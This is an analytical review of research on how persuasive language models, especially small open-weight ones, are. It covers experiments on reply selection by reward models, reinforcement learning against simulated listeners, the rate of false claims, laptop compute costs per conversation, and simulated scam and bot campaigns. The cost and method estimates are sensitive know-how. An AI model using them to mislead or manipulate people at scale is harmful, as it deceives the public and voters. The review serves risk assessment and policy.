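The benefit of persuasive fine-tuning also depended on participants' initial agreement. Among those with low initial agreement, the model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments beat the conspiracy version by 0.146. The lead was 0.075 in the middle of the range and only 0.019 among those with high initial agreement. This is probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Initial agreement was also an average over ten unrelated statements, so it may partly measure how readily someone agrees in general. The paper's estimates for the other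 comparisons are harder to trust. For example, the estimated lead of GPT-4 over neutral text in the middle of the range is 0.127, even though the two groups changed by almost the same amount.

Dalmiere and colleagues chose issues on which opinions had shifted easily in earlier research, but the results still varied by issue. Opinions changed by an average of 0.22 on statehood for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, but by only 0.02 on whether social media makes people stupid. The team did not preregister the study, which they describe as an oversight. A larger, preregistered repeat with an ordinary 8B model and a current frontier model would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

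### Learning from likes

An earlier attempt to train small models for persuasion used social media data instead of survey participants. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Singla and colleagues collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets. In most pairs, the same company account had posted two similar tweets within 45 days, and one had received more likes. The researchers, most of them at Adobe, trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict likes and to rewrite the less popular tweet. They called their set of tests PersuasionBench.

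The 13B model picked the more popular tweet about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o at its best. For rewriting, an automatic judge compared the models' tweets and rated each model on the Elo system used to rank chess players. The best 13B version averaged about 1,300, GPT-4o 1,251 and GPT-4 1,213. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of contests. In the conference version, Singh and colleagues (2025) conclude that small models can surpass models 13 to 100 times larger. The 7B model's rating of 1,099, however, was below that of an untuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

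The judge was another 13B model trained on the same data, including the tweets used in the test. A model trained on these tweets was therefore likely to write in the style the judge had learned to reward. Anthropic found in its own study that automatic scores did not correlate well with human judgements.

Likes are also a doubtful measure of persuasion. One tweet in the data invites people to win a computer monitor, and people can like it without changing their minds. Singh and colleagues did use human data, including the before-and-after opinions from Anthropic's study, but they asked their model to predict those opinions. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real answers, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.51. Predicting how people react to an argument is a different skill from writing a persuasive one. The study was an early sign that narrow training can make up for size on a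 narrow task, but it did not test whether the small models' own texts changed anyone's opinion.

### What one message leaves out

A written message cannot answer a particular reader's objection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that conversations in the large British experiments of 2025 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. This advantage may depend on the setting. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

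A short text may also hide differences between models. Staying on topic for 200 words is easier than remembering what someone said ten minutes ago and using it well. Hackenburg and colleagues think it plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that a text this short cannot show, so persuasiveness could rise more steeply with model size in conversation.

Propaganda usually reaches people many times, often from accounts that appear independent. An experiment with one exposure cannot show whether repeated messages add to the effect, stop adding to it or irritate people. Participants also read an anonymous argument in a survey, so the experiment does not test messages that exploit a relationship, such as a request for money that seems to come from a grandchild.

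Participants in these experiments also see no rebuttal. Anthropic found that its models wrote their most persuasive arguments when their instructions allowed them to invent facts and sources, but participants read these arguments with no opponent to point out the inventions. On social media, someone may correct a false claim within minutes, or it may spread for days uncorrected.

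## Experiments with live conversation

In a conversation, people can object, ask for evidence or change the subject, and the model has to respond. Most of the evidence on how well open-weight models persuade people in this setting comes from a large British study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political positions, on subjects from housing to national security. In all, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants includes repeats. Those who talked to a persuasive model had to complete at least two exchanges, and on average they stayed for seven, or nine minutes.

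### Size and post-training

Developers differ in how they post-train their models, so a simple comparison of large and small models can confuse the effect of size with the effect of a developer's skill. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and fine-tuned them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Persuasiveness rose with training compute roughly like this:

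gain in points = 1.83 × log₁₀(larger compute ÷ smaller compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Across all 17 models in the comparison, including closed models post-trained by their developers, it added 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the frontier models of early 2025 would gain only about 3.2 points over them.

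The straight-line fit may overstate how much more persuasive the largest models become with added compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, the effect rose by about 3.1 points between Qwen's 0.5B and 7B models, but by only about 1.4 points between the 7B model and Llama 3.1 405B. A flexible curve predicted models held out of the fit slightly better than the straight line did, but the difference was not significant, so the evidence for flattening is weak.

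These results provide little evidence that model size matters more in conversation than in a single message. In the American experiment with 200-word messages, ten times as many parameters added 2.9 points, and that increase takes about ten times the compute if the training data stays the same. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different countries and issues.

Among models with their developers' own post-training, compute and persuasiveness were not reliably related. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in one version in August 2024 and another in March 2025. Outside estimates put the two versions at the same training compute. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinion by 3.5 points more, a bigger gain than the trend predicts from a hundred times the compute. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which probably took about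 five and twelve times as much compute, respectively.

The open-weight model Qwen1.5-72B moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers' generic fine-tuning and by 8.7 with Alibaba's own post-training, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Anyone can download the more persuasive Alibaba version. Llama 3.1 405B also reached 8.7 points with only the generic fine-tuning. Before anyone had trained them to persuade, both models were therefore about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading closed model that year, which moved opinion by 8.4 points.

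### Choosing among candidate replies

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that it would imitate them. The second left the persuading model's weights unchanged and used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how persuasive each is likely to be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

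The table gives the effect on opinion in points, compared with the control group. The 95% intervals extend about 0.7 to 0.9 points on either side of the estimate for the Llama models and 1.2 to 1.4 for the others.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned on successful conversations | Reward model picks replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
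| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | not tested | 8.09 | not tested |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | not tested | 8.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | not tested | 11.50 | not tested |

Fine-tuning had no reliable effect. Averaged over the two Llama models, it added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69. This fits poorly with the single-message experiment in which training on persuasive examples made an 8B model's texts clearly more persuasive. However, that model had first been trained on conspiracy texts, which may have made its writing worse.

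The reward model added 2.32 points on average and about 3 points for the 8B model, a rise of 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the result as "as or more persuasive" than the August 2024 GPT-4o. The figures support only "as persuasive", because the 0.4-point lead over GPT-4o is well within the margin of error. GPT-4.5 was still about 2.5 points ahead in the same experiment.

Even so, this is the study's most important result for judging open-weight models. An 8B model runs on a laptop, and this one matched a closed model that was less than a year old. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing power could potentially build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on closed models.

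### What the small model depended on

The system that matched GPT-4o used a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o as its reward model, so a closed model chose every message that participants read. Hackenburg and colleagues did the fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Someone who copied the system exactly would have to send the training examples, and then every conversation, to OpenAI, which could inspect them and close the account. That person would lose most of the privacy of self-hosting.

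Training the reward model also took 56,283 conversations in which people talked with GPT-4o and rated their opinions before and after. At nine minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours. The same team later paid participants about £12 an hour, and at that rate the conversations would cost around £100,000. A government or a large company could easily afford this, but most individual fraudsters could not. The researchers have not published the conversations, so nobody can download them along with the weights.

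For each turn, the system had to generate and score at least 12 replies instead of generating just one. The extra computation is a smaller obstacle because an 8B model is cheap to run, but it makes the system slower or more expensive than the model's size suggests.

The 8B model's starting point may also make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. The researchers started with a version that had only their generic fine-tuning, whereas most people would download the version with Meta's own post-training, which the experiment did not include. For the closed models, which all had extensive post-training, the reward model added 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could be because such models write more uniform replies, leaving less to choose between. If so, choosing among replies might add less than 3 points to Meta's post-trained 8B model, though that model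 might also start above 6.

However, the method does not require GPT-4o in particular, and a good open-weight model might learn to score replies just as well. The researchers also think their gain is probably a minimum, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, and a reward model that could choose between strategies would have had a wider range of replies to choose from. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's if something reliable selects them, but much weaker evidence that someone with only a laptop and open-weight models could build the selector.

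### Training on simulated listeners

Replacing the human participants with language models would remove most of the cost. Liu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) trained a persuader this way in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. The persuader was Qwen3-4B, half the size of the Llama model. The larger Qwen3-14B played the listener, and another copy of it judged the finished conversations. All the models in the system were open-weight except OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which helped produce the training scenarios.

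Each simulated listener had a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief, a threatened sense of identity or a dislike of being pressured. The persuader had to infer this reason from the conversation. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training strengthens those that score highly. The score depended partly on whether the listener finally agreed and partly on how the judge rated the persuader's strategy. The rest came from private questions put to the listener after each turn, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The researchers measured how strongly the listener model leaned towards "yes" and rewarded the persuader when that leaning grew.

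In 120 new scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships, the trained 4B model got full agreement 52.5% of the time. The best untrained model in the comparison, Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. The method also worked on listeners not used in training, although success varied from 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener to 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only listeners' growing openness to the proposal, ignoring the final answer and the judge's rating, full agreement fell to 19.2%, as listeners became more receptive but did not commit. Experiments on people have found a similar gap between changing their attitudes and getting them to sign petitions.

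No human took part, and the paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether the skill would carry over to people. The British experiments give a reason to doubt that it would. The trained model opened about 80% of its conversations with questions about the listener's concerns and made its proposal later. The closest strategy in the British experiments, drawing out people's views before arguing, was the least persuasive of the eight tested on real people, and moved opinion by 1.5 points less than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The tasks were different, and asking questions first may well suit a personal decision better than a political issue. But the simulated listeners also followed written rules that made them resist pressure and repetition, so the persuader may have learned those rules rather than anything about people.

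*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found earlier that reinforcement learning made even small models much better at persuasion. Its training environments drew on records of people persuading one another and on Bayesian persuasion, a theory about which information to reveal to someone who updates their beliefs rationally. Using human records may make the training more realistic, but a higher score in such an environment doesn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion, and language models have often been poor stand-ins for human listeners. Until someone tests one of these trained models on people, the two studies show mainly that the training is cheap and raises scores in the training environments.

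### Facts, true and false

The British study also found that personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds, which gave the persuader or the reward model the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some cases, details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than 1 point. At least for political arguments, a propagandist would therefore gain little from stolen voter profiles.

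Information helped much more. Models instructed to argue with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, could explain this. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's claim counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

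Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

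This is strong evidence that fact-filled conversations persuade, but not that the number of claims is itself the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, and a strategy that produces more claims also changes the conversation in other ways. For example, the reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps better claims or a better fit with what the person had just said.

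The models' claims were often wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers', rated 19% of all claims as more inaccurate than accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
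| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

When the newer GPT-4o used information to persuade, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. Among the ten open-weight models with identical fine-tuning, larger ones were more accurate. But GPT-4.5, one of the most persuasive models in the study, got more than 30% of its claims wrong in one experiment, about the same share as the 8B Llama model.

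The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than a version told to use real facts. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made far more false claims might be more or less persuasive. But inaccuracy did not visibly reduce persuasion, which is the more relevant finding for a propagandist. A small open-weight model's unreliability would rule it out for many honest uses, but it is little protection against the model's use for persuasion.

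To estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, given their combination of model, strategy, training and personalisation. They based each prediction on other conversations so that lucky results would not affect the selection. These 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

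### Closed models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled humans across 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people by 5.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

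The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI's replies matched human length and speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against the AI fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants also rated the slower AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood fell about half as much.

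Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. The experiment limited length and speed together, so its results don't show which of the two made more difference. They also don't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of whatever else a longer reply can include.

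All six AI models in the study were closed: two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any conclusion about open-weight models is therefore an inference. If most of the advantage comes from writing long, fact-filled replies quickly, open-weight models should share it. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, and even a small model on a laptop can write several times faster. Large open-weight models can also supply enough relevant claims to fill a reply, and in 2024 they already matched GPT-4o in conversation. The best open-weight models of late 2026 can very likely out-argue an ordinary person by text, and quite possibly a debater.

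It is less certain how a small model would compare with the debaters. The 8B model reached 9.0 points with its reward model and the debaters reached 8.3, but these results are not directly comparable. They come from different experiments, with different issues and control groups, and the debaters had helped choose issues on which they expected to do well. Volume also cannot fully explain how persuasive a model is, since the equally fast models in the 2025 study ranged from 1.2 to 11.8 points.

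In the fundraising experiment, 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. It was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though the size of that ratio is very uncertain. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who donated gave an average of 12.9 pence more of the £1 available to them.

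Of the conversation experiments, this one is the closest to fraud, because people gave away real money after talking to a stranger. But the money was a small bonus, it went to a well-known charity, and the canvassers had to type. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments, so the result is a poor guide to how much a small open-weight model would raise.

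### An open-weight model against paid humans

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) directly compares human persuaders with an open-weight model. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while a human or AI persuader in a chat window argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first experiment and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model far too large to run on a laptop, in the second.

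DeepSeek was able to mislead people taking a quiz. Participants who took it alone got 75.3% of answers right. Those who talked to DeepSeek got 57.8% right when it argued for the wrong answer and 83.6% when it argued for the correct one. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so this part of the evidence is solid.

The comparison with human persuaders is weaker because the second experiment had none. Liu and colleagues instead used the humans from the first experiment and compared only the two types of question that both experiments included. Quiz takers chose the answer they were being persuaded toward 62.6% of the time with DeepSeek and 59.3% of the time with humans, which is not a significant difference. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, DeepSeek succeeded significantly more often, at 34.7% compared with 28.2% for humans. Since the two groups came from separate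 experiments, some other difference between them could explain part of that gap.

Claude significantly outperformed the humans overall, by 7.6 points, and for both correct and wrong answers. The experiment does not provide a reliable measure of the difference in persuasiveness between Claude, the closed model, and DeepSeek, because their questions were partly different and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

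Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's success may have come from expressing strong conviction, with words such as "completely" and "totally", but other results don't fit this explanation well. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and had no overall lead over people, and in the 2026 study with debaters the AI used fewer of them than the humans did. The amount of text doesn't explain the quiz results well either, since DeepSeek wrote more than three times as many words as the human persuaders without gaining an overall lead. Perhaps extra information is less useful when the question is trivia that people either know or don't.

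DeepSeek's influence also declined during the quiz. It began about 7 points above the human level and fell by 0.8 points with each question, so its lead was gone by the tenth. The decline was concentrated in the questions where DeepSeek argued for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while DeepSeek argued against it went along with DeepSeek less often afterwards (57.4% compared with 67.0%). Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. People who recognize one false argument may therefore become harder to fool. Recognizing false arguments was easier in this quiz than it would be in most situations, because participants already knew some of the answers and had been told that the help might be unhelpful.

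### After the conversation

In the British study of 2025, researchers contacted some participants again a month later. Those who had talked with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the initial change. In the experiment that also included a written message, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while the effect of a single 200-word message by the same model fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The advantage of conversation therefore shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2.

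The estimate for the written message is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation may have kept a modest advantage, but its lead did shrink significantly. This makes conversation look less worthwhile for someone who wants to change opinions for longer than a few days. It requires minutes of a person's attention and a model that can respond to objections, while a short text requires neither, and small open-weight models can write competent ones.

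In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months, still 1.5 points more than the human persuaders' effect. Nobody has published a similar follow-up for an open-weight model, although there is no obvious reason why people would forget its arguments faster or slower.

Both follow-ups studied people who had discussed an issue once or a few times. A propagandist or a companion app could talk to the same person every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a question for future research. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, but the quiz experiment gives some reason to expect the effect to weaken when the persuader is often wrong, since people trusted DeepSeek less the more they dealt with it.

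## Calculations of the computing power a persuasive model needs

In the British experiments, an 8B model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a reward model selected its replies. Different people pay for the computing power such a model needs. A developer pays to train the base model and releases the weights for free, someone who wants a more persuasive version pays to adapt it, and whoever uses the model pays a little for each conversation.

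### Training, adapting and running

The fragments of text that models read and write are called tokens, and each is about three quarters of an English word. For every token a model writes, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

compute to write text = 2 × parameters × tokens written

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training run took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations.

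The 2026 experiments with debaters provide a realistic conversation length. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI wrote 294 words per reply and that the median conversation had six exchanges. An 8B model would need roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations to write those 1,764 words, or about 2,350 tokens. A million such conversations would take about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train the model.

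Adapting the model also takes little computing power. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on 9,270 successful conversations and trained the reward model on 56,283. The table assumes 3,000 tokens per conversation, one pass through the data, and an 8B reward model instead of GPT-4o, which the study used. The times assume 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, about a sixth of the peak speed that *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) gives for a workstation graphics card with a launch price of $4,649.

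| Task | Operations | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 475 years |
| Fine-tuning it on successful conversations | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 7 hours |
| Training an 8B reward model | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 days |
| Writing one conversation | 4 × 10¹³ | under 1 second |
| Writing a million conversations | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 9 days |

The training figure is the most reliable, because Meta has published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The adaptation figures could easily be several times too low. For instance, if every reply counted as a separate training example, the reward model would take about a week to train. Even so, the main expense of adapting the model is paying people to hold the 56,283 conversations, at around £100,000.

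The conversation figure leaves out reading, which also takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. If the software stores its work from earlier turns, reading the instructions and the other person's messages adds perhaps a third. If it rereads the whole conversation before every reply, the total is about five times higher. A million conversations would still take only one four-thousandth of the training compute.

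### A conversation on a laptop

A computer generating text for one person rarely reaches the speeds in the table, because it has to read the whole model from memory for every token. Benazir and Lin explain that the processor is idle for much of that time. The maximum speed is therefore roughly the memory's bandwidth (how much data it can deliver per second) divided by the size of the model.

*GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip and 48 gigabytes of memory. The memory delivers up to 273 gigabytes a second, and Qwen 2.5 7B takes up 4.7 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the laptop should generate at most about 58 tokens a second with this model. The paper reports a plausible 46 tokens a second for summarising news articles. It also reports 97 for quiz answers of about 15 tokens, which is faster than the memory allows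 and probably reflects the difficulty of timing such short answers. The paper's averages of 42 to 59 tokens a second for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are therefore probably too high. About 40 is a safer figure for an 8B model writing long replies.

At 40 tokens a second, the laptop writes 30 words a second and finishes a 294-word reply in about 10 seconds. In the 95 seconds that the debaters took to write 54 words, the laptop could write about 2,850 words.

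An older machine is slower but still fast enough. Apple ran Llama 3.1 8B on a Mac with an M1 Max, a chip from 2021. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 doubled its speed to about 34 tokens a second. Speed falls as conversations get longer, because the computer must also read a stored record of everything said so far. The Mac generated 29 tokens a second with room for 4,096 tokens, enough for the six exchanges, and 21 with room for 8,192.

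Newer small models can be much faster. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) measured 111 tokens a second on an M2 Pro chip with an 8B model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. That model's persuasiveness is still unknown.

The MacBook would need about a minute to write its side of a conversation, and just under two years to write a million of them one after another. Benazir and Lin list a similar MacBook Pro at $2,499 and spread the price over two years of use. At that rate, a million conversations would use up roughly one laptop, or a quarter of a cent per conversation. Even at 100 watts, the laptop would use only about 1,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Debaters earned £30 an hour, or £7 for a typical 14-minute conversation, before bonuses. This compares only the cost of writing. A propagandist would also need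 accounts to write from and a million people willing to talk for 14 minutes.

The laptop is much less suited to reply selection. Writing 12 candidates one after another would take about two minutes per reply, longer than the debaters took, and the reward model would still have to score them. Writing them in parallel would be faster because each time the computer read the weights, it could use them for all 12 candidates. A server with several chips could do this quickly.

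### The value of selection in training compute

Selection is slow on a laptop, but it can replace an enormous amount of training. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4o took. Hackenburg and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 51 times the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the models in their comparison, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 1.59 points, so the expected gain from 51 times the compute is

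1.59 × log₁₀(51) ≈ 2.7 points

Using the reward model to choose among 12 replies raised the 8B model's persuasive effect by 3.0 points. By this calculation, that is about as much as the gain from training with roughly 50 times the compute.

The result depends on several uncertain numbers. The interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 2.13, so 51 times the compute could add 1.8 to 3.6 points. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is wrong by a factor of three, the result changes by about 0.8 points in either direction. The gain from selection is uncertain by roughly a point.

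Smaller errors hardly matter on a logarithmic scale. For example, the study lists 4 trillion training tokens for Qwen1.5-110B, but the compute figure beside it fits 3 trillion. Correcting this would change the model's expected effect by only 0.2 points.

The reverse calculation, which estimates how much extra training compute would match a gain of 3.0 points, is much less precise. The compute multiplier is ten raised to the power of the gain divided by the slope. The pooled slope gives a multiplier of about 80, but the ends of its interval give about 26 and 640. "Worth 50 times the compute" is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

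Comparing two Llama 3.1 models avoids relying on the estimate for GPT-4o. According to published figures, the 405B model took 51 times as much compute as the 8B model. Hackenburg and colleagues gave both the same generic fine-tuning, and the 405B model was only 1.7 points more persuasive. With selection, the 8B model was 1.3 points more persuasive than the 405B model. Both differences are uncertain by about a point, but they suggest that the pooled slope understates the value of selection.

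Selection also shifts some of the compute from training to running the model. If an 8B reward model scored the replies, writing and scoring 12 candidates would take about 24 times the compute of writing one, which is less than half of what Llama 3.1 405B needs for a single reply. With a 70B reward model, the small model would no longer use less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. But the study used GPT-4o to score replies, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute that takes.

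### Simulated campaigns

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the most detailed attempt to extend such figures to whole campaigns. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that governments pay too much attention to models that need a lot of compute and too little to those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Each score was an average across six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, apparently the year to early 2025.

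Other estimates show a similar trend. Epoch AI finds that reaching the same general capability takes around six times less training compute each year. This is compatible with a tenfold fall in model size, because developers train small models on more text per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter and the 405B version on about 39. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

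Puri then simulated four kinds of campaign, using historical cases to set their scale:

- fraudulent emails to the staff of a company, like those that cost the equipment maker Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015
- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit in two weeks
- phone scams with a cloned voice
- fake nude images for blackmail, on the scale of an app from 2019

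To estimate the compute, Puri divided each campaign into tasks, such as writing an email or producing a second of speech, and measured how much small models needed for each task on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then randomly varied the length of the campaign, the number of messages and the size of the model. The upper estimates were multiplied by ten to allow for unforeseen work, such as researching victims. Ten V100s would still have covered every campaign, and Puri estimates they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

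Ten chips are far more than anyone would need to generate text. At 75 tokens per tweet, the whole Brexit campaign comes to about 5 million tokens, which the MacBook could generate in 34 hours. If the accounts had instead held 65,000 conversations of six exchanges each, three MacBooks would have needed about 15 days.

Voice calls are harder because the reply has to come within a second or two. A 30B model at 16 bits takes up 60 gigabytes, so writing 30 tokens in one second means reading 1,800 gigabytes from memory. That is more than twice what Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip Puri uses for comparison, can read in that time. A smaller model or fewer bits per weight would solve the problem.

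### Why limits on compute would hit ordinary users

Puri also considers whether governments could lower their limits on compute enough to catch such campaigns. Those limits would also catch many legitimate users, who need more compute than the campaigns do. A few thousand short messages can do harm, whereas a business may process data all day or train its own model. Puri estimates that one standard training run for a recommendation system takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, and that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. Generating the Brexit tweets with an 8B model would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations.

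Puri's figures do not support the paper's further claim that each of the five legitimate workloads in the study needs more compute than any of the campaigns. By the 2-operations rule, the Brexit campaign takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations across the model sizes and tweet lengths that Puri allows. Puri estimates that transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre takes only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations, and that screening a company's email takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

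The paper's email estimate contains a multiplication error. Sending 1,000 employees 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, takes 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 given in the paper. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶, which is still only the bottom of the range for the tweets.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the Brexit campaign would still allow the call centre, but it would also stop the recommendation system and probably the protein research. Enforcing it would be even harder, because it would have to apply to laptops.

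Puri says the compute for one academic experiment, the protein study, could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, but a "piece" can be a single token. With an 8B model, the same compute would produce about 80,000 to 800,000 tweets. That is enough for between one and a dozen Brexit campaigns, which is still a lot for one experiment.

### What the simulation assumes

The size trend uses benchmark scores to represent ability, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. Benchmarks can also understate how persuasive a small model is. In Epoch AI's data on models for consumer hardware, Llama 3.1 8B scores 26% on a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, about the same as guessing, while GPT-4o scores 49%. But in the British experiments, the 8B model had about 70% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion, even without a reward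 model.

Puri also assumes that models under 30B are good enough to carry out the campaigns, while acknowledging that this is "not totally proven". Puri cites the American study of single messages as showing that 7B models were more persuasive than humans, but that study found no model significantly better than its human writers. Puri also relies on experiments with the closed model Claude 3.5, noting that open models of about 32B have since overtaken it in a popular ranking. The later British experiments support the assumption better, at least for political conversation.

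The conclusion about harm depends most on the choice of historical cases. Puri describes the Brexit accounts, which posted an average of five tweets each, as part of a campaign "thought to have influenced" a major political event. Whether the accounts changed any votes is disputed, and Puri does not estimate their effect. If the campaign had little effect, the simulation shows only that someone could repeat it with a small amount of computing power.

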